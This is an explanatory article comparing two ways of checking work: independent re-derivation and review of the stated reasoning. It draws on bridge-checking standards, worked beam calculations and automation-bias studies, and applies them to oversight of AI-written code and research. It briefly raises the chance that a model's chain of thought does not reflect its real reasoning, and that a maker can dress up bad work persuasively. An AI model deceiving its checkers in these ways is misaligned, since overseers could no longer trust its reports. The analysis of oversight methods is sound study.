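# Overseeing AI work by deriving results again or by reviewing the reasoning

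## Two ways to check work you did not do

Oversight of AI work means deciding whether to rely on something an AI system has produced, such as a calculation, a computer program, a proof or a research finding. The problem is older than AI, since engineering firms and scientific journals have long asked one person to approve another's work, usually in much less time than it took to produce. The *maker* is the person, firm or AI model that produced the work, and the *checker* is the person, firm or AI model that decides whether others can rely on it. Both start from the *brief*, which is the question, the assumptions, the data and the standards that the work has to meet.

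One way to check work is *re-derivation*, in which the checker works out the result again from the brief, without using the maker's working, and compares the two results. The other is *reasoning review*, in which the checker reads the maker's stated steps and judges whether each one holds and whether any is missing. Re-derivation requires a checker who can solve the problem and a brief with enough information to solve it, while reasoning review requires the maker to have written down the steps. Structural engineers have faced this choice for about half a century, and they grade their checks by how independent the checker is of the maker.

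### One beam, checked twice

Suppose a floor beam is simply supported, meaning it rests on a support at each end and can rotate freely there. It carries an evenly spread load of *w* per metre along its span *L*. The designer needs to know the largest bending moment, the turning effect inside the beam that tends to bend it, because the beam must be strong enough to resist it.

Each support carries half the total load, *wL*/2. At a distance *x* from one support, the bending moment is the upward force of that support times *x*, less the effect of the load on the stretch in between. That load is *wx*, and it acts at an average distance of *x*/2:

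*M*(*x*) = (*wL*/2)*x* − *wx*²/2

The moment peaks at the middle of the beam, where *x* = *L*/2, and there it comes to *wL*²/4 − *wL*²/8 = *wL*²/8.

Suppose the brief gives a span of 8 metres and a load of 10 kilonewtons per metre, roughly a tonne on every metre. The correct answer is 10 × 8²/8 = 80 kilonewton-metres (kN·m). But the maker has read the span off the neighbouring bay on the drawing, and hands over this:

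> Span *L* = 6 m. Load *w* = 10 kN/m. Maximum moment = *wL*²/8 = 10 × 6²/8 = 45 kN·m.

The moment grows with the square of the span, so understating the span by a quarter understates the moment by 44%. Even a beam that could resist 50% more than 45 kN·m would be too weak.

The checker who re-derives works from the brief, without looking at the maker's sheet, and gets 80. The maker got 45, so the work fails the check. The checker now knows that one of the two results is wrong, but not which one or where the fault lies. Somebody has to read the working to find out, although a checker with a good eye for numbers might notice that 45/80 is exactly (6/8)² and guess the fault from that.

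The checker who reviews the reasoning starts with the working. The formula is right for this beam and load. The arithmetic is also right, since 36 times 10 is 360 and an eighth of that is 45. Everything after the first entry follows from it, so a reviewer who checks only whether each line follows from the one before will approve the calculation. To find the error, the reviewer has to compare the "6 m" with the brief. That comparison shows exactly what is wrong, and the correction takes seconds.

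If the brief itself gives the span as 6 metres but the supports on site are 8 metres apart, both checks miss the error. The maker calculates 45 kN·m, and the checker who re-derives the result also gets 45. The checker who reviews the reasoning compares the span with the brief, finds the same figure in both, and approves. Both checkers have done their job as defined, but the beam will have to resist 80 kN·m. To catch this error, someone has to check the brief itself by measuring the site, calling the architect, or noticing that 6 metres looks short for the room. A wrong brief is only the simplest way for a maker and a checker to end up with the same error.

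### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker's *miss rate* is the share of wrong results that the checker accepts, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct results that the checker rejects. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a checker who approves everything has a false alarm rate of zero, and one who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero.

Most checkers can catch more errors by accepting that they will also reject more sound work, or the reverse. Two competent engineers seldom get identical numbers for a real structure, because they simplify it differently. A checker who re-derives the result must therefore decide how close counts as agreement. If the limit is 5%, a maker who took the span of the beam as 7.8 metres would report about 76 kN·m, just under 5% too low, and the error would pass. A limit of 2% would catch it, but would also reject sound work based on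 a slightly different model of the structure. A reviewer of reasoning makes a similar choice about how many unexplained steps to accept.

Both rates depend on whether the result is correct, regardless of how the maker reached it. Suppose a maker writes down half the true load, 5 kN/m, and also misremembers the formula as *wL*²/4. The two mistakes cancel, giving the correct answer of 5 × 8²/4 = 80 kN·m. Re-derivation accepts this answer, but reasoning review should reject it. By the definition above, that rejection is a false alarm, even though the reviewer has found two real faults. Anyone who later corrects the load and reuses the sheet will get twice the true moment. So a low false alarm rate is not quite the same as good judgement about arguments, and which matters more depends on whether anyone will use the working again.

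### When the maker is an AI model

The beam example is simplified, but it is not far from real practice. In *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, Prevatt (2026) observes that discussion of AI in the profession tends to centre on load calculations, connection design checks and compliance with building codes, because these tasks are already highly structured.

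The AI systems are mostly *language models*, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Many of them write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. Someone reviewing the model's reasoning would read this text, which is much like the maker's sheet above. Whether it reflects what actually led the model to its answer is a separate question. An *AI verifier* is a model used as a checker. It receives a question and a proposed answer, and returns a verdict or a score. Using a verifier still means choosing between the two approaches, since some verifiers go through the chain of thought step by step and others solve the question again and compare answers.

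The choice has become pressing because AI now produces so much work. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models write about 90% of the code for the company's programming tool, Claude Code. The number of changes entering Anthropic's main codebase each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. AI is also doing more research, though less evenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents, models that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They also fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

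OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's agents as carrying out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. Much of what is left to people is therefore deciding what to trust. At Google, Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes a team whose bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

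Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at the engineering firm Walter P Moore, expects checking AI work to get harder as models improve. His firm tried a model on the licensing exam for American professional engineers and found it about 70% accurate. He told the American Society of Civil Engineers that if models eventually get things right 98% of the time, he would see no more reason to let them run a whole design unsupervised, and the remaining 2% would be harder to identify and correct.

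A hypothetical example illustrates this remark. A checker that misses 25% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct calculations reviews 1,000 calculations from each of two makers.

| Out of 1,000 calculations | Maker right 70% of the time | Maker right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 300 | 20 |
| Wrong results the checker accepts | 75 | 5 |
| Wrong results the checker rejects | 225 | 15 |
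| Correct results the checker rejects | 35 | 49 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 87% | 23% |

The stronger maker is safer, since 5 errors get through instead of 75. But more than three in four of the checker's objections to its work are groundless, compared with just over one in ten for the weaker maker, and each groundless objection takes someone's time to clear up. A checker in that position might start objecting less often, which would raise the miss rate.

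The table also holds the miss rate fixed, which may be too generous. If a maker improves by shedding its obvious errors first, the remaining errors will be subtle, and the same checker will miss a larger share of them. Reynolds was giving a practitioner's expectation and reported no measurement of it. Still, the part of his claim that depends only on rarity follows from the arithmetic.

Real miss rates are hard to measure because doing so requires knowing which errors got through. Anthropic tried to estimate one by examining the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. It found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release, which puts the miss rate for this set of bugs near two thirds. These bugs had all escaped the checks in place at the time, so they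 were probably harder to find than the average bug. The figure also doesn't measure false alarms.

### Testing the product, and checks that mix

Both approaches examine the work before anyone relies on it, whereas testing examines the finished product. An engineer can load the completed beam with sandbags and measure how far it sags, and a programmer can run a program and check its output. The sandbag test would expose the wrong span even if the brief was wrong, because the beam on site is 8 metres long whatever length the documents give. But a test covers only the conditions the tester tries, and it can't be done until there is something to test. A bridge can't be tested until most of the money has been spent, and a forecast of how a structure will behave in fifty years can't be tested until long after it is made.

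In software, tests take little effort and a team can usually undo a bad change, so it can do much of its checking by testing. Even so, a programmer who writes tests from a mistaken specification will pass a program that follows that specification.

Many checks combine these activities. An engineer reviewing a colleague's calculations may read most of them, but roughly estimate the bending moment in the largest beam before looking at the colleague's figure. Wang describes a procedure with more layers for Claude Code. Claude runs the tests on its own change, and a second agent reads the changed lines without access to the conversation in which the first agent wrote them. More agents then search the change for bugs in parallel, and verifiers vote on each reported bug, which should reduce false alarms. A classifier decides, based on risk, whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two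 people, though changes to certain parts of the code always need a person's approval. Anthropic's staff then use the new version before the public does.

Between June and September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging for the arrangement as a whole, but the improvement cannot be credited to any one layer, and the reversal figure includes only errors that somebody noticed.

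Most of the reading in that procedure is reasoning review, with the code itself standing in for the stated steps. The fresh context makes it partly like re-derivation, because the second agent does not see the first agent's reasoning for the change. In full re-derivation, another agent would write the same change from the brief alone, and the checker would compare the two versions. Two values for a bending moment can be compared at a glance, but two correct programs may share no lines, so the checker would have to run both on the same inputs and compare their behavior. Re-derivation is then hard to distinguish from testing.

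## How structural engineering grades its checks

Bridge engineers can seldom rely on testing as programmers do, so they need to check designs on paper. For British motorways and trunk roads, the rules for these checks date back to a series of accidents around 1970.

### Four bridge failures and the Merrison report

Four large steel box girder bridges failed within about two years. A box girder is a long hollow beam made of thin steel plates. It is light for its strength, but a thin plate under compression can buckle, or fold sideways, at a load well below the one that would crush the steel.

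Four bridges failed during construction between November 1969 and November 1971. The first, over the Danube in Vienna, buckled but did not fall. In June 1970, part of a bridge at Milford Haven in Wales collapsed, killing four workers. A span of the West Gate Bridge over the Yarra in Melbourne fell that October and killed 35. The last, over the Rhine at Koblenz in Germany, collapsed and killed 13. A half-built bridge may stick out from its last support with nothing under the far end. The forces in it can therefore differ greatly from those in the completed bridge, and a calculation for the completed bridge doesn't cover them.

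The British government appointed a committee of inquiry under Alec Merrison, a physicist who ran Bristol University. The committee called for independent checks of the engineer's design and of the contractor's method of erection and temporary supports. It also called for a clear division of responsibility between engineer and contractor, and for qualified supervisors on site. The committee drew up new design rules for box girders because the existing British code gave too little guidance on how they buckle. An independent check alone could not have filled that gap, since a checker relying on the old code would have known no more about buckling than the designer did.

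According to National Highways' standard CG 300, *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), the Ministry of Transport then stopped examining the computations behind a design but continued to examine the criteria and methods. It required a certificate that someone independent had checked the design and the computations. For all but minor structures, it also added a stage called *approval in principle* to settle the type of bridge, the materials and the methods of analysis.

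National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A roads, has kept this arrangement. Its *Design Manual for Roads and Bridges index* (2025) listed version 0.2.1 of CG 300, dated February 2025, as current at the end of April 2025. The company had marked that version as superseded by April 2026, so engineers on live projects need to consult its successor for any changes to the clauses on checking.

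### Agreeing the basis of the design

Under CG 300 the maker is the designer, and the checker is the organisation responsible for the independent check. A third party, the *approval authority*, agrees the basis of the design at the start and accepts the certificates at the end.

The approval in principle records this agreed basis and serves as the brief. The model form in the Highways Agency's *Technical Approval of Highway Structures on Motorways and Other Trunk Roads* (1989) had entries for the traffic loading, the headroom, the standards that apply and any proposed departures from them. It also required a diagram of the idealised structure, the simplified version of the bridge that the designer would analyse, and the assumptions behind the stiffness of each part. So a good deal of engineering judgement goes into the design before anyone calculates a bending moment.

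The approval authority assesses the proposed criteria and methods. It considers the ground conditions, whether the existing records are good enough, and whether the site needs further investigation. But National Highways excludes calculations and detailed drawings from the submission, and warns that the authority will not review any sent anyway. This is a form of reasoning review that covers the premises and the plan but not the arithmetic. For the floor beam, the authority could question the span, the load or the choice of formula, but it would not see the designer's calculation of the moment.

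Once the authority has signed, the designer must follow the document. Any deviation makes the approval invalid until the authority agrees to a revision, and the approval lapses after three years if construction has not begun. The designer and the checker, not the authority, remain responsible for their own work, including the arithmetic.

### What sets the category

CG 300 has four categories of structure, numbered 0 to 3. The designer proposes one, and the approval authority agrees to it or asks for a higher or lower one. They weigh the likely consequences of a failure, the complexity of the design and the cost of the structure over its whole life. National Highways says the boundaries are not rigid, but it lists structures that normally belong in each category.

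| Category | Examples | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single spans under 5 m; retaining walls between 1.5 m and 2.5 m high | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 1 | Single spans from 5 m to just under 20 m that cross nearly square; retaining walls from 2.5 m to just under 7 m | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 2 | Everything that fits none of the other categories | A separate team, which may belong to the designer's organisation |
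| 3 | Any span over 50 m; movable bridges; bridges with suspension systems; post-tensioned concrete; novel designs | A team from a separate organisation |

Many of the features that put a structure in category 3, such as high redundancy, make it hard to analyse. A structure is redundant when its loads can reach the ground by more than one route. This often makes it safer, but the designer has to work out how much load takes each route.

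Suppose a beam is 16 metres long, carries 10 kN/m, and has a third support at its middle. If all three supports are firm, the largest bending moment is over the middle one and equals 10 × 8²/8 = 80 kN·m. If the ground under the middle support is so soft that the support sinks and carries nothing, the beam spans the full 16 metres and the moment is 10 × 16²/8 = 320 kN·m. Two engineers can do the arithmetic correctly and still differ by a factor of four because they made different assumptions about the ground. The category 3 list also includes "difficult foundation problems".

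A structure also falls into category 3 if it has critical parts that are hidden or hard to inspect. These parts don't necessarily make the analysis harder, but an inspector is less likely to notice an error once the structure is in use, so the check on paper has to catch more.

Cost used to affect a structure's category more directly. In 1989 the Highways Agency guidelines placed structures estimated at over £2 million, in 1988 prices, in the top category, and allowed certain simple ones under £50,000 into the lowest. The 2025 lists contain no such thresholds, although whole-life cost is still part of the overall judgement. Cost is a rough guide to how much a failure would matter, and probably a worse guide to how likely the designer is to make a mistake, since a long wall of standard design can cost more than a short bridge of a new kind.

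Under CG 300, novelty is a reason for more checking whatever the size of the structure. A design in category 0 or 1 must follow the standards throughout. If the designer later proposes a *departure*, meaning a criterion that the standards don't cover or that conflicts with them, the authority reviews the category and will typically raise it to 2. Under the Highways Agency's *Technical Approval of Highway Structures* (2002), a departure automatically moved the structure to category 2 unless the authority judged that the departure had little or no structural effect. Engineers have had years to find the faults in a standard method. A designer who departs from it loses that protection, which extra checking partly replaces.

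### How far the checker stands from the maker

Clause 2.67 sets out who may check a design. In every category, an engineer other than the designer must check it, even for a 3-metre culvert. For category 2, a separate team must do the check, though it may have the same employer as the design team. For category 3, the check team must come from another organisation.

Each step removes another influence that maker and checker might share. A second engineer in the same team will not repeat a clerical error, but has probably sat in the same meetings and formed the same understanding of the job. A separate team within the firm may have missed the meetings, but it probably uses the firm's usual methods and software, and it has an interest in the firm meeting its deadline. A different organisation avoids most of these influences, although its engineers may have had the same training and will follow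 the same national standards.

Even a category 3 checker is not a complete outsider, because the designer proposes the checking organisation. The approval authority then agrees to the choice based on the organisation's experience and competence. The arrangement was much the same in 1989, when the designer appointed the checker subject to the agreement of the Department of Transport's bridge engineers. A firm that hopes for further nominations has some reason to stay on good terms with designers. The authority's consent guards against an incompetent choice but does less to counter that incentive.

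The leader of the check team and a senior representative of the checking organisation both sign a certificate that they have exercised professional skill and care, and construction cannot begin until the authority has accepted the certificates. In its 2002 standard, the Highways Agency distinguished technical approval from quality assurance, which formalises and records good management practice but does not ensure that calculations are correct. The agency held that quality assurance could supplement technical approval but never replace it.

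### Separate calculations, comparable results

Clause 2.74 is central to the system. It requires the checker's analytical models and analytical work to be independent of the designer's, and it bars the two from exchanging calculation sheets or anything similar. The checker therefore has to derive the results again. As National Highways words it, the clause applies to every category, not only category 3, so the engineer who checks a small culvert also has to do a fresh analysis, even if it takes only a page. The categories differ in how separate the checker must be from the designer.

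The check does cover much of the designer's output, including the drawings, the specification and the bar bending schedules, which list the size and shape of every steel bar in the concrete. The checker must also confirm that the drawings accurately reflect the calculations. Since the checker has no access to the designer's calculation sheets, the practical way to do this is presumably to compare the checker's own results with the drawings.

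Such a comparison can catch errors that a review of the calculations alone would miss. Suppose the designer correctly calculates that a beam needs bars 25 millimetres thick, but the drawing shows the same number of 20-millimetre bars. A bar's cross-sectional area is proportional to the square of its thickness, so the drawing provides only (20/25)² = 64% of the required steel. The calculation sheet contains no error, but a checker who works out the required steel independently and compares it with the drawing will find the shortfall.

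The comparison can also spare the two teams a pointless argument. If the designer's figure for the bending moment is 3% below the checker's, but the structure as drawn is 20% stronger than either figure requires, the difference doesn't affect safety. The checker compares the two sets of numbers only to find out whether the structure will work.

Clause 2.74.1 allows the designer and checker to consult each other to make sure that their results are comparable. This is sensible, since two teams can easily report different quantities under the same name. For example, one may include the deck's weight when it reports the force in a column while the other leaves it out, so their figures would differ even if neither had made a mistake.

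Consultation can help the teams locate a fault without opening each other's calculation sheets. The designer who misread the span of the floor beam got a maximum moment of 45 kN·m, while the checker got 80 kN·m. If they also compare the force on each support, they will find that the designer has 10 × 6/2 = 30 kN and the checker has 10 × 8/2 = 40 kN.

The designer's support force is 3/4 of the checker's, but the designer's moment is only 9/16 of the checker's, or 3/4 squared. If the designer had used the wrong load, both results would be off by the same fraction, because both are proportional to the load. The difference therefore points to the span, so the designer knows to check that entry.

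The same conversation can also destroy the independence that clause 2.74 protects. If the designer says that the span is 6 metres, and the checker takes this on trust and corrects the supposed mistake, both teams will report 45 kN·m. The ban covers calculation sheets and similar analytical work, but one engineer can still pass an assumption to the other in conversation. Independence then depends largely on the checker going back to the approval in principle, or to the site, before changing a figure.

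National Highways also notes that the two teams need not use the same method of analysis. One might build a detailed computer model of the whole deck while the other treats it as a row of simple beams. They may also choose the same method and run the same program. Each team must take responsibility for whether its programs are accurate and suit the job. In 1989 the Highways Agency also left designers to make sure that someone had used an alternative method to verify any small in-house programs that replaced hand calculations, which amounts to re-deriving the programs' results.

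### When the two results differ

Under CG 300, a checker who thinks part of the design needs to change sends a report to the designer and the approval authority. The designer and checker then try to settle the matter themselves. If they can't, they must immediately notify the authority, whose listed tasks include resolving their differences.

Under the 1989 procedure, if the authority could not resolve a dispute, it passed the matter to the Department of Transport's Bridges Engineering Division with a recommendation, which the head of the division could endorse. The division also dealt with disputes over what a code or standard meant, and its head could issue a directive. Such disputes need someone to rule on them, because two competent engineers can read the same clause differently and each calculate correctly from their own reading.

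The authority does not normally examine computations, but it may have to examine one closely to settle a technical dispute. Detailed review of the reasoning is therefore reserved for cases where re-derivation has already found a discrepancy. This uses expert time efficiently, provided that wrong designs do produce discrepancies. If both teams arrive at the same wrong figure, the authority has no reason to review the computations.

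Timing affects how well this works. The Highways Agency wanted the check to proceed alongside the design as far as possible, so that the teams could resolve differences as they arose, and CG 300 still allows this. A designer who learns in the second month that the main beams are too weak can change them fairly easily. After a year, the foundations, the drawings and the construction programme may all depend on those beams, and everyone involved has a motive to find that the checker was mistaken. Working in parallel also brings more contact between the teams, with the risks already described.

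### The checker signs the brief

Before submitting the approval in principle to the authority, the designer has to agree its design criteria with the checker. CG 300 introduced this requirement when it replaced the standard BD 2/12 in 2020. Both designer and checker sign the approval in principle.

For a few weeks, the checker in effect reviews the designer's premises. Involving the checker this early makes sense because comparing the two teams' results is worthless if they analyse different structures under different loads. The checker may also know something about the ground or the form of bridge that the designer doesn't, and an objection is far easier to deal with at this stage than after the detailed design.

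The drawback is that the checker then shares those premises. National Highways tells checkers to follow the agreed approval in principle, so only their analysis is independent. If that document wrongly describes the middle support of the 16-metre beam as firm, both teams will calculate 80 kN·m, and their agreement will provide no evidence about the ground.

The rules let a checker challenge a bad premise, since the report a checker sends when changes seem necessary can concern the approval in principle as well as the design. But the checker has to notice the problem first, and has already signed a document that endorses the assumption. Engineers may be slower to question something they have signed, though how much slower is hard to say. The collapse of a ferry walkway at Ramsgate in 1994 showed the danger of a shared mistake.

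The approval authority is the remaining safeguard, since it appraises the ground conditions and design criteria but did not write them. However, it knows the structure in the least detail. Whether three parties protect better than two against an error in, for example, the stiffness of the ground depends on whether any of them asks for a new borehole or they all rely on the same report.

### Checking how the bridge goes up

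Changing the construction method can undermine a sound check, because it changes the problem that the maker and checker solved. The failures around 1970 all happened during erection, and in 1974 the British authorities issued a separate memorandum on the independent checking of erection proposals and temporary works for major highway structures. The Highways Agency withdrew the memorandum in 2002, when it brought temporary works into the main standard.

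CG 300 grades temporary works mainly by whom they could harm. If they can affect only people under the main contractor's direct control, and nobody else's property, the contractor's own procedures determine the check. If they need an independent check of their effect on the permanent structure but are away from the public, they get the same category as that structure. Temporary works that could affect a road or another public place go into category 2 or 3, unless the authority agrees that the risk is relatively minor. A simple scaffold over a road open to traffic may therefore get a stricter check than the small bridge it is used to build.

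Designers must also state any assumptions about the construction process that significantly affect the design. If the contractor then proposes to erect the bridge in a way that leaves different stresses in the finished structure, the authority has to accept an addendum to the approval in principle or further certificates before erection starts. A certificate covers a particular set of conditions, and a correct calculation for a deck that a crane lifts into place in one piece may be of little use for a deck that workers push out from one bank.

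### Other ways to grade a check

EN 1990, the European standard for the basis of structural design, sets out a similar scale of checks in its Annex B. At design supervision level 1, the people who prepared the design check it. At level 2, people other than those originally responsible check it, following their organisation's procedure. At level 3, a different organisation checks it. The level rises with the consequences of failure, from farm buildings that people seldom enter to grandstands and concert halls. The second generation of the standard, published in 2023, keeps the three levels but calls them design check levels, and it grades designers' qualifications and experience separately.

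Level 3 resembles a British category 3 check, but level 1 is weaker than any check CG 300 allows, because the British rules require a second engineer even for the simplest structure. The European levels also mainly specify who checks. Unlike clause 2.74, they do not forbid the checker to see the calculations, so a separate organisation could satisfy level 3 by reading the designer's work carefully. Two checks can therefore have the same organisational independence but involve quite different work.

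In Germany, each state recognises individual experienced structural engineers as competent to check other engineers' designs. An engineer with this status is called a *Prüfingenieur*, or checking engineer. The details vary between states, but in many cases the building authority appoints the Prüfingenieur and an official scale sets the fee. This addresses a weakness in the British arrangement, because a checker appointed by the authority has less reason to please the designer, and a fixed fee means checkers gain no advantage by offering a cheaper, less thorough check.

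The German Prüfingenieur, by contrast, reads the designer's calculations and drawings and makes comparison calculations where they seem useful. Reading the calculations makes it easier to find the cause of an error and lets the checker concentrate on the parts that look doubtful. It also exposes the checker to the designer's way of seeing the structure, which the British ban on exchanging calculation sheets is meant to prevent. Germany relies more than Britain on the checker's standing and judgement, and less on keeping the two analyses separate.

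Florida's rule is closer to the British one, but its category numbers are easy to confuse with Britain's. The state's Department of Transportation sorts bridges into two categories, with the more complex ones in category 2. In Britain, category 2 is the middle of the range, and a second team in the designer's own firm may do the check. A category 2 bridge in Florida is therefore more likely to correspond to category 3 in Britain.

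Florida requires an *independent peer review* of complex category 2 bridges by a firm with no other part in the project. The firm must verify the design independently, using different programs and processes from the designer's, rather than only check the designer's plans and calculations. The rule was already in place when a footbridge in Miami collapsed during construction in 2018.

On this point Florida's rule is stricter than CG 300, which allows the checker to use a different method but doesn't require it. If two British teams both use a commercial program that mishandles a certain kind of joint, they can build separate models without exchanging calculation sheets and still get the same wrong force in that joint. A different program would probably expose the fault.

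## The case for deriving the result again

For major bridges, Britain and Florida both require the checker to calculate the forces again, although reading the designer's calculations would usually be quicker. The main argument for recalculating is that a checker who has not seen the working cannot be influenced by it. The check also doesn't depend on the maker's honesty, because a maker who wants bad work approved can make the explanation more persuasive, but that doesn't change the number the checker gets from the brief.

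Nyarfadi (2026), in *Engineering Verification Through Independent Reasoning*, applies this thinking to AI reviewers. While developing a software platform, Nyarfadi gave several AI systems the same engineering problems without letting any of them see the others' reasoning. The systems tended to find different kinds of fault, but often reached the same conclusion through different reasoning. Nyarfadi compares reliance on one model, however capable, to a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown stops everything else. This is one developer's account of one project, with no controlled comparison, so it is more useful as an explanation of the position than as evidence for it.

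### A load the maker never considered

A checker who starts from the brief may also think of something the maker left out. Suppose the earlier 16-metre beam, with two equal spans on three firm supports, is made of reinforced concrete. The 10 kN/m is the weight of goods stored on the floor, and the beam's own weight is small enough to ignore.

The maker applies the load to the whole beam. The moment over the middle support is 80 kN·m, so each end support carries 40 − 80/8 = 30 kN. At a distance *x* from the end, the moment is 30*x* − 5*x*², which peaks at 45 kN·m when *x* is 3 metres. The maker chooses the steel bars along the bottom of each span to resist 45 kN·m, and every step of the calculation is correct.

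But the owner may fill one span with goods and leave the other empty. The moment over the middle support then falls to 40 kN·m, and the end support of the loaded span carries 40 − 40/8 = 35 kN. The moment in the loaded span is now 35*x* − 5*x*², which peaks at about 61 kN·m at 3.5 metres, over a third more than the bottom bars were meant to resist. The far end of the empty span also lifts with a force of 5 kN and needs fixing down.

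A reviewer might notice the missing case, but nothing in the maker's calculation prompts them to look for it. A checker who derives the result again has to decide where to put the load before calculating anything. But that checker may also load the whole beam without thinking, and then the two results will agree.

### Errors caught in time, and errors built

Good examples of errors caught by independent checks are hard to find, probably because the designer usually corrects the drawing and nobody publishes anything. The best source in Britain is CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), to which people voluntarily report safety concerns.

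The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) describes a 2016 CROSS report in which a building control officer spotted a recurring calculation error in a design. A flaw in the design software had caused the error, and the designer had submitted the work without noticing it. The report recommended that firms check and validate everything their own software produces.

ICE's summary does not say whether the officer recalculated anything or just noticed that a figure looked wrong. Still, re-derivation is well suited to catching this kind of fault. Flawed software makes the same mistake on every job, so a designer who uses it daily has no reason to find the output odd. A hand calculation or a different program would probably expose the mistake.

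Even a rough calculation can be enough to reveal a serious error. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS* describes a concrete slab built with less than half the reinforcement it needed. The slab cracked, and the owner had to have it significantly strengthened. This happened partly because nobody had done a basic hand calculation or independently reviewed the computer model.

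Suppose such a slab spans 6 metres and carries 12 kN on each square metre. If it simply rests on a support at each end, a strip one metre wide has a maximum moment of 12 × 6²/8 = 54 kN·m. If the computer model gives 25 kN·m, the checker can tell within a minute or two that something is wrong, even if the estimate is 20% out. An estimate that rough would not reveal an error of 5%.

Formal checks can also fail. Building Engineer's *Critical issue with staircases in public building discovered* describes a defective design that passed every level of formal checking before someone on site noticed the problem. These cases show how a fresh calculation can expose an error, but not how often it does. Experiments are more useful for that.

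### How a suggestion sways the person checking it

People who have seen a figure tend to stay close to it when they make their own estimate, which psychologists call *anchoring*. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a suggestion because it comes from an automated system. A person who reviews an AI's reasoning is exposed to both, since the reasoning usually comes with its conclusion.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images, after being shown suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

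| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They still got fewer than half of these mammograms right.

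The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms without a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions that the AI was simulated. The experiment measured how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI, and the figures may not apply to a product in daily use.

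A smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for bulges in the arteries on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI wrongly reported a bulge, inexperienced readers working alone rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. When they saw the AI's false finding, they did so in only 7. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

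Expertise gave full protection in one experiment and only partial protection in the other, though both had very few experts. These results imply that the people who most need to be shielded from the maker's answer are also the least able to produce a good one themselves, which is a problem for re-derivation.

In an essay for TIME, doctors who assessed an AI tool for MRI scans conclude that radiologists should first read the scan carefully themselves and only then use the tool as a second opinion.

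### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this order along with two other ways of slowing people down. They call such measures *cognitive forcing* because they interrupt a quick decision and push the person to think it through. The 199 participants, recruited online, had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each photographed meal and choose a substitute with a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave wrong advice for a quarter of the meals, always because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

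Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately, with a list of the ingredients it had recognised and an explanation of the replacements it proposed. In the forcing designs, participants had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the same advice. Other participants had no AI.

| Participants | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
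|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

The AI's error was an omission, like the missing load case. For example, a bowl of rice would be in the photograph but not on the AI's list. About half the people working alone picked out the right ingredient, while those who had the list and the explanation almost never did.

Cognitive forcing recovered some of that loss, but Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs and found no significant differences between them, so the benefit of deciding first is hard to separate from that of being delayed. People who decided first could also change their answer once they saw the advice. A checker who re-derives a result and then quietly adjusts it after seeing the maker's gives up some of the protection too.

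Recording a first answer at least makes it possible to ask why someone changed it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms before they saw the AI's assessment. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they kept their rating but became more confident in it, the main reason was trust in the AI, not anything new they had seen in the image.

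A trial with doctors gives reason to doubt that it helps to answer before seeing the AI's opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, asked 70 doctors to diagnose written cases with help from a version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered alone first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing it. The 3-point difference in final scores could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher.

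The AI alone averaged 87%, the highest score of all, so doctors who relied on it usually got a good answer. Similarly, people in Buçinca and colleagues' study did better across all meals when they had the AI. But a checker's job is to catch the minority of cases in which the maker is wrong, and an average over all cases is a poor measure of that. Everett and colleagues did not report separate scores for cases where the AI was mistaken, so their results are a good reason to show doctors the AI's opinion, but we can't use them to determine which order catches more of its errors.

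### AI checkers that answer the question first

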